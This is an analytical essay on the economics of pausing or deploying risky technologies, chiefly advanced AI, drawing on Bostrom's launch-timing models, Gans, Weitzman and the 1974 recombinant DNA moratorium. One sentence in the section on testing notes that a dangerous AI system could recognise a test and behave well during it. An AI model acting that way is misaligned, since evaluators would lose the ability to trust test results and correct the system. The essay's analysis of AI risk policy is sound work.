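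Faster growth lowers the acceptable hazard because it raises the loss from being trapped but hardly changes what a short wait gives up. A one-year wait gives up about a year of extra output, which depends on how good the technology is today, while being trapped means losing the whole future, whose value depends on how powerful the technology will become. The rule that only the ratio of gain to loss matters can therefore mislead here, because growth raises the long-term gain and the long-term loss together but not the gain at stake in a short delay.

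The wait need not be long. Suppose the hazard of 0.01 combines a 40 percent probability that the technology is disastrous, a 5 percent yearly hazard if it is, and a 50 percent chance of being unable to switch back. If no disaster occurs, fears would fall and the quality gap would widen, making adoption worthwhile after about three years, even at 5 percent growth.

Unlike faster growth, higher initial quality weakens the case for waiting. At 5 percent growth, immediate adoption would be borderline if the new technology started at 1.75 times the old one's quality instead of 1.5, even though its damage would be larger in the same proportion.

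### When this result fails

Acemoglu and Lensman also calculate how quickly a whole economy should adopt such a technology. They assume that the old and new technologies start at equal quality, that the new one has a 20 percent chance of being the disastrous kind, and that damage ranges from one to five times a sector's output. The sectors with the least to lose should adopt first. Full adoption should take about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6 percent a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent.

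These figures depend heavily on the 4 percent discount rate. When growth is 3.8 percent, damage in the distant future counts for almost as much as damage today, so the total is enormous. With an 8 percent discount rate and the other numbers unchanged, full adoption would take about 26 years at the lower growth rate and 17 at the higher one. Faster growth would speed adoption in this case because it would widen the quality gap before the growing damage came to dominate. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that faster growth always slows adoption after some date, but an economy may finish adopting the technology before then.

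Damage must also grow with the technology's power. Acemoglu and Lensman's *Online Appendix* (2024) proves that if damage is fixed, faster growth speeds adoption, because the technology's benefits eventually outweigh the harm. In the example above, fixing the damage at its starting level of 3 would make the expected loss 0.25 at 3 percent growth and 0.19 at 5 percent. The sector should then adopt in both cases, by a wider margin at 5 percent.

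For the result to hold, even damage that grows must be larger than the output of the technology causing it. Otherwise the technology still does more good than harm after the disaster, and faster growth makes being stuck with it less harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman therefore limit the result to "large" damages in the version they published in 2024. If every sector could switch back without loss, η would be zero and any technology better than the old one would be worth adopting at once.

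Acemoglu and Lensman argue that damage from AI is likely to grow with its abilities. A better system for producing disinformation, for example, would do more harm. This is plausible for misuse, but their model leaves out the possibility that better systems also help people defend themselves. Nobody has measured how the two effects compare. Their result that faster progress calls for more caution is therefore best read as a warning about one kind of technology rather than a general rule.

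### Harms that only use can reveal

So far, people have learned about the danger by letting time pass. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, calls this "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where harms show up only when people use the technology. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short test but still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

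If harms appear only in use and people can withdraw the technology, early deployment has extra value as an experiment. In the two-period example, deploying everywhere reveals the truth after one period. People then keep a safe technology and withdraw a harmful one. The expected value of doing this is 2(1 − p)G − pL, which is positive if p is below 2G/(2G + L). With a gain of 10 and a loss of 25, the threshold is 44 percent. (Gans's general formula has a minus sign where his own derivation gives a plus; corrected, it gives the same 44 percent.)

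For the same gain and loss, the threshold for deploying now varies greatly depending on how people learn and whether they can reverse the decision.

| | Time reveals the harm | Only use reveals the harm |
|---|---|---|
| People can withdraw the technology | 29% | 44% |
| People cannot withdraw it | 17% | 29% |

The bottom right figure assumes that people must deploy everywhere or nowhere. Gans also considers limited deployment, in a case where deployment is irreversible and the chance of discovering a harm equals the share of the economy using the technology. With a 20 percent probability of harm, the best plan is to deploy to 80 percent of the economy first, slightly less than would be best without learning. With a 30 percent probability, full deployment has a negative expected value, but the prospect of learning justifies a larger initial deployment than would otherwise be best. Starting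 at a little under half scale is worth about 1.1, because good news would allow everyone to benefit later.

Charlier reaches a related conclusion in *Effet irréversibilité et information endogène*, using the release of genetically modified organisms. The irreversibility effect may disappear if people can get new information only by making an irreversible commitment.

A trial makes most sense when limiting its size also limits the harm it can do. Gans has in mind harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which people can observe and respond to. But even a small release of a technology that could cause extinction might do all the damage, leaving nobody to use the information. Advocates of learning by doing therefore need to show that the first accident would be survivable.

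For a company that expects better products soon, a trial can also be better than either full deployment or waiting. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026) models a firm that can install an AI system now, run a small pilot or wait. Faster progress makes waiting more attractive relative to installing now if the installed system would capture little of the later improvement. If installing the system taught the firm nothing, this would be true whenever the firm's chance of wanting the later system exceeded the share of the improvement that the early system could capture. A pilot is better than waiting only if the skills it builds are worth more than it costs. Tewari, a venture investor, does not include harm to anyone outside the firm, so the model supports business pilots but not risky public trials.

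### Halting can be hard to undo too

The argument for waiting assumes that people can easily go ahead later, but the Center for Growth and Opportunity points out that governments rarely repeal regulations. Suppose, in the original example, that the pause might stay in force even after everyone has learned that the technology is safe. Waiting is worth 8 if the pause ends on time and nothing if it never ends, compared with 6 for deploying now. Deploying now is therefore better if the chance that the pause becomes permanent is above one in four.

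A pause with an end date, or a speed limit that regulators adjust as evidence arrives, would reduce this risk. Some losses from delay would still be permanent. Skilled teams may break up, and people who die waiting for a medicine can't benefit from it later. Bostrom's timing model centres on those deaths.

Precautions may also be irreversible. *Scientific progress and irreversibility* (Gollier, Jullien and Treich, 2000) cites the economist Charles Kolstad's example of pollution control. If a country builds expensive equipment to reduce emissions and then learns that the pollution does little damage, it can't immediately recover the money. The prospect of better information is then a reason to delay the precaution. Before applying the irreversibility effect, we therefore have to compare how hard each mistake would be to undo. If deployment could cause ruin, wrongly deploying is clearly the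 harder mistake to undo, because even an expensive halt leaves people able to change course. For smaller harms, halting may be harder to reverse.

### When better information favours less caution

Even if a harm is irreversible, the prospect of learning more about it can justify either less activity now or more. In 1980 the economist Larry Epstein published a general test for which is the case, based on how the future loss from a little more activity today varies with people's beliefs.

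Gollier and colleagues apply the test to a product that may turn out to be toxic. People choose how much to consume in each of two periods, and the damage depends on the total that has built up. Between the periods, research gives them a better idea of how toxic the product is. Expecting this research affects consumption today in two opposite ways. People worry less about consuming now because the future looks better on average when they can adjust to what they learn. But the news could be very good or very bad, which makes the future more variable, so they may also want to keep more in reserve.

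The second effect is larger only if people's prudence is more than twice their risk aversion. Prudence means how strongly people increase their savings when their future income becomes riskier. For the utility curves Jones uses, this requires γ to be below 1. With log utility, the two effects cancel. With γ = 2, the value behind many of Jones's low thresholds, the prospect of better information would lead people to consume more of the suspect product today.

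This result applies when people can make up for heavy use now by cutting back later. Gollier and colleagues also ran simulations in which people can't reduce the accumulated stock faster than it decays. With γ = 0.5, the most informative research they considered cut first-period consumption from 10 to 4 without this limit, and to less than 2 with it. With γ = 2, the limit pushed consumption down while the prospect of information pushed it up, and their net effect changed direction as the information improved.

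Narain, Hanemann and Fisher (2002), in *Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect*, think economists have made too much of such exceptions. They argue that Gollier and colleagues' conditions are sufficient but not necessary for the irreversibility effect. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* also finds that the effect holds more widely than economists had recognised, but that it fails when people are very unwilling to shift consumption between periods, which means a high γ in Jones's utility curves.

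The dispute matters more for deciding how fast to deploy a technology than for deciding whether to halt it. Narain and colleagues accept that Arrow, Fisher and Henry proved the effect for all-or-nothing choices, and the decision to release something that nobody can recall is close to that kind of choice. The prospect of better science is a weaker argument for restraint when the choice is a matter of degree, such as how much of a polluting fuel to burn this year.

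### The recombinant DNA moratorium

Biologists tried a pause of this kind in 1974, soon after they learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. That July, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to postpone two kinds of experiment. One would give bacteria genes for antibiotic resistance or toxins that they did not naturally carry. The other would insert DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. Such experiments usually used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, and nobody could be sure of recalling a dangerous strain once it escaped. The scientists urged caution with other animal DNA but did not ask for a halt to all genetic research.

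The pause was voluntary and lasted about seven months. In February 1975 around 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of the work should resume under safeguards that matched the estimated danger. These included secure laboratories and weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside them. The participants still ruled out some experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned the recommendations into detailed rules for the research it funded.

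During the pause, scientists learned more about how to contain the risk than about how large it was. More direct evidence of its size came after work resumed, when NIH scientists put the DNA of a mouse virus into bacteria inside a maximum-security laboratory. They reported in 1979 that the bacteria were far less able to infect mice than the virus itself. By then NIH had begun to relax its rules. The moratorium therefore supports both the case for waiting and part of Gans's argument, because the pause gave scientists time to design safeguards, but they needed carefully contained use to learn more about the size of the risk.

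The pause probably did little harm. It covered only some experiments, and scientists were producing human insulin in bacteria by 1978. Its benefit is much harder to judge. No known epidemic has come from this research, but that could be because the safeguards prevented one or because the danger never existed. The pause also involved a small community of researchers with little commercial money at stake, who could agree to stop and start again far more easily than competing companies could.

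## How long to wait when waiting also costs lives

The pause in recombinant DNA research delayed little that anyone urgently needed. Waiting is harder to justify when a technology could save people who would die during the delay. Bostrom compares launching superintelligence to heart surgery. A patient with severe heart disease has a small chance of dying each day without an operation, and a much larger chance of dying on the operating table. A successful operation gives the patient many years of better health. Bostrom prefers this comparison to the more common one with Russian roulette because a patient who refuses surgery, unlike someone who refuses to play roulette, is still in danger.

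A patient may also postpone the operation in the hope of a safer method. Bostrom's simplest model compares launching now with never launching, so its 97 percent threshold doesn't account for this option. His other models calculate the best time to launch, given that safety research makes a catastrophe less likely each year while people continue to die of other causes.

### When to stop waiting

Let m be the yearly hazard of death for people alive today, p the probability that a launch would kill everyone, and r the rate at which safety research reduces p. If p starts at p0, it falls to p0e^(−rt) after t years. Now suppose the upside is so large that a person alive today cares only about living to enjoy it. Their chance of doing so is

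e^(−mt) × (1 − p0e^(−rt)),

which is the chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds.

Each further year of waiting cuts the probability of catastrophe by about rp, but it also brings a probability m of dying first. Dying first makes a difference only if the launch would have succeeded, so its cost is m(1 − p). Waiting is worthwhile as long as rp is greater than m(1 − p), and the time to launch is when

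p = m/(m + r).

With Bostrom's death rate of one in 40 a year, m is 0.025. If safety research reduces the risk at a rate of 10 percent a year, the threshold is 0.025/0.125, or 20 percent. A risk that starts at 50 percent takes about nine years to fall to that level.

In this formula, the best time to launch doesn't depend on the size of the benefit. A person who dies before the launch loses the same future as a person killed by it, so making that future ten times better makes both losses ten times worse.

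Smaller benefits do affect the threshold. If a successful launch lowers the yearly hazard of death to m1 but doesn't otherwise improve life, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of (m − m1)/(m + r). This is the threshold for launching now rather than never, multiplied by m/(m + r). The table keeps r at 0.10 and the starting risk at 50 percent.

| Life expectancy if the launch succeeds | Threshold if the alternative is never | Threshold if people can wait | Best wait |
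|---|---|---|---|
| 60 years | 33% | 7% | 20.1 years |
| 100 years | 60% | 12% | 14.3 years |
| 200 years | 80% | 16% | 11.4 years |
| 1,400 years | 97% | 19% | 9.5 years |
| No limit | 100% | 20% | 9.2 years |

In this example, a larger upside raises the halting threshold, but never above 20 percent, and most of the rise comes before life expectancy reaches 200 years. To defend launching at a risk of 40 percent, someone would have to argue that people are dying faster or that safety research is achieving less than the example assumes, not that the future would be even better. With a life expectancy of 1,400 years after success, waiting nine and a half years gives people an average of about 900 more years, compared with 700 if the launch happens at once.

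Bostrom's value for m, 2.5 percent a year, probably overstates how many people would die during a short delay. The 170,000 daily deaths he cites add up to about 62 million a year, which is less than 0.8 percent of the world's population. A constant hazard of 2.5 percent gives the right average lifespan but puts too many of the deaths in the next few years. With a hazard of 0.8 percent, the threshold for a very large benefit would be about 7 percent and the wait about 19 years. The best wait is somewhat shorter, because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but it is still well over nine years.

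### Impatience and caution

Bostrom also tests the effect of discounting future years. If life after the launch is longer but no better, discounting by 3 percent a year lengthens the wait in the example from 9.5 to 11.6 years. If each year is also twice as good as a year today, discounting shortens the wait from 9.3 to 6.7 years, because people are impatient for the improvement. Discounting also raises the limit on the threshold, since impatience works like a higher death rate. At a 3 percent discount rate, even an infinitely good future would justify an immediate launch only if the risk were below 35 percent.

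Bostrom notes that few people would accept a coin toss that either doubled their remaining lifespan or killed them at once. He therefore values each extra year less than the one before, using the same family of utility curves as Jones but applying it to years of life instead of consumption. He takes a curvature of 0.26 from health studies. This is a mild adjustment, since someone with that curvature would still bet their life on doubling their remaining years if the chance of success were above 60 percent. In the example with a 3 percent discount rate and life twice as good, the adjustment lengthens the wait from 6.7 to about 8.5 years and lowers the risk at launch from 26 to 21 percent.

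### A short pause with the finished system

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up sharply once developers have an AI system capable enough to launch, because researchers can then study the real system and use it to help them. He assumes weeks or months of very rapid progress, about a year of fast progress, several slower years and then very little. In many of the cases he tries, developers should build such a system quickly and then pause for some months or a few years before deploying it.

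The formula for p shows why the pause is short. While r is 1, so that the risk falls by almost two-thirds in a year, the threshold is 2.4 percent and nearly any system is worth holding back. If r drops to 0.05, the threshold rises to 33 percent. Developers of a system with a 20 percent risk should therefore hold it back during the burst of progress and launch it when the burst ends. The system is still not safe by then, but further waiting no longer reduces the risk fast enough to make up for the deaths that occur in the meantime.

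Changes in the death rate also affect how long to wait. AI systems slightly below this level might make the world more dangerous, such as by helping people to build biological weapons, which would favour a shorter pause. An effective treatment for ageing would favour a much longer one. Bostrom calculates that if ordinary medicine were about to cut the death rate by 90 percent within five years, a 50-year delay would harm people no more than a delay of less than ten years would now. Some readers complained that he treats this as a side case and doesn't estimate how likely it is. Their complaint is fair, because the case for hurrying assumes that there is no other way to prevent those deaths.

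Bostrom then lets developers learn about the risk from tests. At the start they consider seven levels of risk equally likely, from 1 to 99 percent, with an average of 50 percent. They run a test each time safety research has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. By the first test the average risk has fallen to 40 percent. A pass lowers the estimate to about 24 percent, while a failure raises it to about 64 percent. The best launch date now depends on the results, so developers should launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it keeps failing. Such tests do not distinguish well between a 10 percent risk and a 20 percent one, and they would be much less useful if a dangerous system could recognise a test and behave well during it.

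A real pause could also go wrong in ways these models leave out, and Bostrom lists more than a dozen. Research might move to less careful countries or into secret military programmes. Chips and algorithms might keep improving, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. He thinks the least risky pause is one where the leading developer uses some of its lead to work on safety, because such a pause would end by itself when competitors catch up. But he puts current leads at only a few months, shorter than many of the optimal pauses in his models.

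### Who agreed to the operation?

A surgeon needs consent from the patient who bears the risk, and developing superintelligence would put everyone at risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. Häggström accepts that requiring every person's agreement would amount to a ban, and asks instead for the consent of at least a solid majority of the world's population.

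He also doubts that most people want what Bostrom's models maximise. He guesses, without survey data, that most would find it absurd to accept even a 1 percent risk of everyone dying for a chance to live to 1,000. Bostrom's evidence doesn't settle the matter either, because it comes from research on how people value longer lives, not on whether they would risk everyone else's life to get one.

No choice of m or r resolves the objection about consent, which also applies to long delays because people who are already dying may not agree to wait. Bostrom points out that the old, the sick and the poor have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose. By the formula for a very large benefit, someone with ten years left should accept a risk of up to 50 percent. Someone with 60 years left should accept only 14 percent, and would want to wait more than 12 years for a risk of 50 percent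 to fall that far. Giving extra weight to people who are worse off would favour an earlier launch.

Another objection concerns a footnote in which Bostrom allows p to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies in the launch. A reader pointed out that killing 97 percent of people for certain, so that the other 3 percent could live for 1,400 years, would then count as an improvement under the simple model, because it would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 42. Nearly everyone would find that horrifying. A 97 percent chance of killing everyone is arguably even worse, because nobody would survive to rebuild.

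Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not which risks are acceptable, and that it ignores fairness and the declining value of extra years. He added that killing people may be morally different from letting technology advance, even if the expected outcomes are the same. The reader answered that the later models have the same problem, though with smaller numbers. For example, if the risk starts at 50 percent and safety research reduces it by 5 percent a year, the best time to launch under these models is when the risk has fallen to 32 percent.

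It isn't clear that Bostrom's moral distinction helps much here, since whoever launched the system would knowingly be exposing everyone else to that risk.

Häggström's other main objection is that Bostrom counts only people alive today, and can disown the conclusions by saying they merely follow from this person-affecting view. Bostrom has told other critics that he doesn't hold the view all things considered, but that it may be part of a more complex ethics and is worth working out separately. He also thinks governments come closer to serving their present citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Barnett (2026) goes further and bases his case for faster AI largely on benefits to the billions of people alive now. He observes that people rarely consider the next billion years when making other decisions.

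People can care more about the present than the future and still care about extinction, and even a little concern for later generations justifies a longer wait. One reader rebuilt Bostrom's model for people who would give up 10 percent of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example with a life expectancy of 1,400 years, they could wait about 20 years instead of nine and a half, and the risk at launch would fall from 19 to 7 percent. People alive today lose little by missing the launch date that is best for them, so that date is a weak argument against waiting longer.

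### Counting future generations

On an impersonal view, the aim is for humanity to reach a very good future, whoever lives to see it. The main danger of waiting is then that something else causes extinction first, and m is the annual rate of that hazard. Nobody knows this rate, but suppose it is 0.001. With r at 0.10, the threshold falls to 0.001/0.101, or about 1 percent. Starting from a risk of 50 percent, the wait rises to about 39 years.

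The table compares the two views for different rates of safety progress, with a very large upside and a starting risk of 50 percent.

| Rate at which risk falls (r) | Threshold, people alive today (m = 0.025) | Wait | Threshold, humanity's future (m = 0.001) | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 71% | None | 9% | 170 years |
| 0.05 | 33% | 8 years | 2% | 65 years |
| 0.10 | 20% | 9 years | 1% | 39 years |
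| 0.20 | 11% | 8 years | 0.5% | 23 years |
| 1.00 | 2.4% | 3 years | 0.1% | 6 years |

The views differ most when safety research is slow. If it reduces the risk by 1 percent a year, people who care only about those now alive should launch immediately, because too many of them would die before the risk fell much. People who care about humanity's whole future should wait 170 years. Both groups treat the benefit as enormous, but they disagree about whose death would forfeit it.

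Bostrom made the impersonal case for patience in 2003. He argued that galaxies last for billions of years, so the value lost by reaching a great future a little later is tiny compared with the value of reaching it at all. On this view, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years. He also noted that someone who counts only existing people would have to balance speed against safety, the problem he took up in 2026.

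The 2003 argument allows a wait of 10 million years, compared with 39 years here, because it weighs the safety gained against the value lost through delay and leaves out the danger people face while they wait. With a background hazard of 0.001, each year of waiting carries a 0.1 percent chance of extinction. Once the risk from the launch is down to 1 percent, another year of safety research reduces it by only about 0.1 percentage points, so waiting any longer would do more harm than good.

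In 2021 Binder published a short model with this structure, whose only goal is to maximise the chance that humanity survives to reach its potential. With safety improving by 10 percent a year and a background hazard of 0.1 percent, the model gives the same threshold of about 1 percent. Binder also noted that someone mainly concerned with their own survival, or their country's, faces a higher hazard and so should accept more risk. A government that saw a 1 percent yearly chance of its own destruction would launch once the technology's risk fell to 9 percent. Sharing a safety technique that cut the risk from 12 to 8 percent could then backfire, because the government would launch instead of waiting.

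### Why standing still may not be safe

The impersonal threshold depends heavily on how dangerous the world is without the new technology. Fossil and historical records suggest that natural disasters alone pose very little danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, cite an estimate that the hazard of natural extinction is below 1 in 870,000 a year. With r at 0.10 and no other background hazard, the threshold would be about 1 in 87,000, and the wait would be 107 years. But nuclear weapons and the ability to engineer diseases have added to the background hazard.

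Trammell and Aschenbrenner argue in the December 2025 version of *Existential Risk and Growth* that most earlier work wrongly treats stagnation as perfectly safe. If dangerous technology already exists, further progress can lower the total risk by bringing protective technologies sooner and by making people richer and therefore more willing to pay for safety.

If humanity has to pass through a dangerous stage of technology, moving faster can lower the total risk. Suppose the hazard during this stage is 0.2 percent a year. If the stage lasts 50 years, the total risk is about 10 percent. If progress is twice as fast, the stage lasts 25 years and the risk is about 5 percent. If progress stops during the stage, the hazard continues forever and catastrophe is eventually certain. Going back to an earlier, safer stage wouldn't help for long, because people would have to live through the same dangers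 again.

The argument about wealth resembles Jones's finding that people value their lives more as they get richer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that new technology always makes the world more dangerous unless society gives up some consumption for safety. People accept the danger while they are poor and spend more on safety as they get richer, so the hazard rises and then falls, a pattern economists call a Kuznets curve. Expecting faster growth also makes people more careful today, because they have a more valuable future to protect. In this model, a larger expected benefit therefore reduces risk as long as society can buy safety.

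The argument depends on conditions that may not hold for AI:

- The hazard must eventually fall towards zero. If it never does, catastrophe is certain at any speed.
- Progress must speed up dangerous and protective technologies together. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give an example in which safety measures improve on a fixed schedule, and faster technology then turns a possible catastrophe into a certain one.
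- The danger must come mainly from living with a technology, not from developing it. If each new experiment carries its own risk, like a pull of the trigger in Russian roulette, doing the same experiments sooner leaves the total risk unchanged, while never doing them avoids it.

Developing several dangerous things at once may be worse still. Suppose doubling the speed of experiments quadruples the hazard per year. The experiments then take half as long, but the total risk roughly doubles. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), an article for business readers, quotes the 2025 version's concession that in such cases the safest rate of growth may be finite, though above zero. 2PM still concludes that slowing down does not reduce long-run risk. This conclusion is too broad, because slowing down would reduce the risk if growth were already faster than the safest rate.

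A pause in AI also differs from stagnation, because medicine, vaccines and the rest of the economy could keep advancing, although more slowly than with AI's help. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that encouraging vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering diseases may reduce pandemic risk more than changing the speed of all research. Their results are a good reason not to halt technology in general, but give little guidance on whether to delay one unusually dangerous technology.

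The hopeful result about wealth also requires a government that can act for everyone. In an online discussion of an earlier draft, *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter relayed researcher Carl Shulman's objection that the model treats policy as a single decision by the whole world. Competing countries and companies may underspend on safety however rich they become.

### A ceiling on risk and a deadline

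All the waiting times so far assume a known value of r. Gan treats the productivity of safety research as unknown and asks whether a regulator can still make two promises. The first is to keep the monthly hazard of losing control of AI below a ceiling close to the AI Futures Project's proposed cap. The second is to delay each stage of development by no more than 12 months, because a rival would need about a year to catch up.

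In Gan's scenario, development at full speed takes 18 months to go from AI that fully automates software engineering to AI that surpasses top experts at virtually everything. Gan assumes a 75 percent probability of catastrophe over those months, a figure taken from an example by the AI Futures Project.

Without protection, the final system's hazard would be about 57 times the ceiling, so safety research would have to halve it almost six times. If the company used all its computing power for safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months and the whole task about 17 months. The company has 30 months, 18 at full speed plus the 12 more that the deadline allows. It therefore cannot keep both promises if safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes. In practice, the research must be a little more productive than that because the company must also develop the system.

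Gan's main plan is to do safety research first and then follow the original full-speed path of development. This works because computing power doubles every six months in the scenario. A company that starts a year late can match the original pace with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and can use the rest for more safety research. Simply going slower would keep each dangerous system in use for longer without reducing the risk of moving on to a stronger one.

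Under the least favourable productivity for which this plan can keep both promises, it lowers the probability of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. Customers lose 13 percent of the value of AI services over five years, and all of it over the first two. If safety research is as productive as in Gan's main estimate, a cheaper version of the plan needs only seven and a half months of safety research at the start and costs 4.1 percent of the five-year value.

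Gan does not measure the lost services and the avoided risk in a common unit, but almost any of the values in Jones's models would favour giving up 13 percent of five years' services for such a large reduction in risk. The weak point is the productivity of safety research. Nobody has measured how much this research lowers the hazard, and Gan fits the figure to the AI Futures Project's judgements. If the true figure is too low, the regulator will have to let the risk exceed the ceiling or let the company miss the deadline, and it would be wise to decide beforehand which.

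A rule that changes with the evidence would depend less on the first estimate. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) studies limits on how fast a technology can spread, which a regulator adjusts as people learn about its dangers. Slow deployment also gives people time to reduce the harm, for example by passing laws or developing vaccines, which in the model is harder once the technology is in wide use. Adjustable limits remain the best protection against uncertainty about how people will learn, and they are the only such rule that the regulator would never later want to abandon.

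## Catastrophic tails and very small probabilities

The waiting models treat the loss from a catastrophe as one known amount, such as the remaining years of everyone alive. Often nobody knows how bad the worst outcome would be, and the average loss depends mostly on events outside all experience. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, argued that the expected loss may then be infinite, a result he called the dismal theorem. If L is infinite, the threshold B/(B + L) is zero, and no finite benefit justifies any risk. His example was climate change, but the argument would apply to any activity whose possible damage has no known limit.

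### How an expected loss becomes infinite

A probability distribution has a fat tail if outcomes become rare only slowly as they grow more extreme. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) compares two distributions for global warming by the end of this century. Both give about a 10 percent chance of warming above 4.5°C. For warming above 20°C, the thin-tailed distribution gives a chance of about 1 in 22,000, while the fat-tailed one gives a chance of 1.7 percent.

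Weitzman's argument combines a fat tail with the way people value consumption when they have almost none:

1. Let consumption today be 1 and let C be consumption in the distant future, after subtracting any damage. Y is the logarithm of C, so a very negative Y means near-total loss. With the utility curves that Jones uses, the value of one more unit of consumption is C^(−γ), which equals e^(−γY). If γ = 2, someone who has lost 99 percent of their consumption values another unit 10,000 times as much as before.
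2. Suppose Y follows a bell curve whose spread is known. Very bad outcomes then become rare faster than the value of consumption rises, so the average value of another unit is finite.
3. In practice people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations. Allowing for every spread that might be the true one turns the bell curve into a distribution with a fat tail, in which the probability of an extreme Y shrinks only as a power of Y.
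4. Far enough into the tail, an exponential such as e^(−γY) grows faster than any power shrinks. The average value of another unit of consumption is therefore infinite. More data makes the tail thinner, but no finite amount of data removes the problem.

Strictly, the theorem concerns this average value of an extra unit. A halting threshold depends on expected utility, which is also infinitely negative if γ is above 1.

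A fat tail alone does not produce this result. In *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, Nordhaus (2010) shows that if consumption, rather than its logarithm, has a fat tail, the average becomes infinite only when γ is high enough for that tail. He measured the tail of past economic disasters using falls in output per person in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007, and concluded that γ would have to be at least 4, which is more risk aversion than people normally show.

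His data are less reassuring than that. The tail is much fatter for falls of more than 70 percent, and the most extreme of those observations all come from Liberia. Nordhaus's cut-off for γ is also one unit too high, because he uses an exponent for cumulative probability in a formula for probability density. The corrected cut-off for the worst disasters is about 2.4, which is within the range of 1.5 to 4 that Pindyck gives as usual. In any case, the history of single countries is poor evidence about how often the whole world might lose nearly everything.

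### Putting a finite value on the worst outcome

The best reply to Weitzman is that the last bit of consumption cannot be infinitely valuable. Nordhaus imagines an asteroid that we could deflect for $10 trillion. If zero consumption is infinitely bad, we should pay whether the chance of impact is one in ten billion or one in 10^1,000,000. Pindyck adds that zero consumption usually means death, and that people put a very large but finite value on avoiding death. He therefore caps the value of an extra unit of consumption.

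The table shows the average value of an extra unit of consumption, relative to its value today, for different limits. The values come from Pindyck's formulas with γ = 2.

| Loss of consumption at which the value stops rising | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 9 | 7 |
| 90% | 12.5 | 12 |
| 99% | 13 | 63 |
| 99.9% | 13 | 298 |
| No limit | 13 | Infinite |

Every limit makes the result finite. With a limit at 80 or 90 percent, the thin-tailed distribution gives slightly more reason to prevent warming, because it puts more probability on moderately bad outcomes. Pindyck concludes that we learn little from knowing only whether the tail is fat or thin.

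But the last column also supports Weitzman, who expected this reply. He wrote that removing the infinity leaves a large number that depends on a limit nobody knows how to set. In his example, there is a 0.5 percent chance of a catastrophe that ends all life, and survival is worth 1,000 times yearly consumption per person. By his formula, society should then give up 83 percent of its consumption to remove the risk. The figure falls to 33 percent if survival is worth 100 times yearly consumption, which is close to usual estimates for one person's life, and rises to 98 percent if it is worth 10,000 times.

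Nordhaus and Pindyck are right that the theorem does not justify refusing every benefit. If the loss is finite, a larger benefit raises the halting threshold. But when the loss L is much larger than the benefit B, the threshold p* is roughly B/L, so a tenfold uncertainty in L makes the threshold uncertain by a factor of ten too.

The probabilities in the tail are also hard to estimate. Weitzman averaged the upper limits of 22 climate studies and added an allowance for gases escaping from thawing soils. He estimated a 5 percent chance that doubling greenhouse gases would eventually cause more than 10°C of warming and a 1 percent chance of more than 20°C, but called these figures "wildly uncertain". Nordhaus objected that averaging the limits gives a weak study as much influence as a strong one. In his example, pooling a sample of 10 with a sample of 10,000 leaves an error of about 0.02, while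 averaging their separate errors gives 0.36.

Nordhaus also noted that the theorem does not compare policies. If nothing can stop the largest asteroids, they should not affect what we do, however much damage they would do. The same problem arises in deciding whether to halt a technology. Ruin may be possible either way, and if it counts as infinitely bad, both options have an infinite expected loss and the theorem cannot rank them. Weitzman himself asked how to compare the tail risks of climate change with those of possible remedies such as nuclear power and geoengineering.

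### When the gain has a fat tail too

The distribution in Weitzman's main example is symmetrical, so uncertainty also makes extreme growth more likely. His dismal result comes from the shape of the utility curve. If γ is above 1, utility has a ceiling but no floor, so extreme gains add little and extreme losses dominate. If γ is below 1, the reverse is true, and the same distribution makes expected utility infinitely positive. The choice of γ therefore determines whether gains or losses dominate, regardless of the evidence.

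If utility has neither a ceiling nor a floor, a technology may have no expected value. Suppose a technology might bring a gain of 2 with probability 1/4, a gain of 4 with probability 1/8, a gain of 8 with probability 1/16 and so on forever, and losses of the same sizes with the same probabilities. Each possible gain adds 1/2 to the average and each possible loss subtracts 1/2. Pairing every gain with a loss gives a total of zero, but counting two gains for every loss makes the total grow without limit, and counting two losses for every gain makes it fall without limit. The expected value is undefined because no order of counting is the correct one.

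Limiting only the gains would make this technology infinitely bad, and limiting only the losses would make it infinitely good. Jones avoids both results because his preferred curves have a ceiling and he gives extinction a finite value. Anyone who limits only one side should explain why, since there is some reason to think that a life can be only so good and just as much to think that losing it can be only so bad.

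### Taking a small risk many times

In *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)* (2014), Taleb, Read and colleagues give a different argument for refusing any risk of ruin. Someone who keeps taking a small risk of ruin will eventually be ruined. For example, taking a 0.1 percent risk 1,000 times gives about a 63 percent chance of ruin (1 − 0.999^1000). They conclude that society should treat any genuine risk of total ruin "as if it were inevitable".

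If a decision is a one-off, its risk stays at 0.1 percent. Taleb and colleagues answer that whatever makes one such risk seem reasonable will make the next one seem reasonable too. This isn't always true because people who have gained more also have more to lose, as in Jones's first model. Suppose the world is worth 100 and each success adds 1. The threshold for the first gamble is 1/101, or about 1 percent. After 900 successes the world is worth 1,000, the threshold has fallen to 0.1 percent, and people should stop. They avoid certain ruin, but the 900 gambles the rule allowed carried a combined risk of 59 percent.

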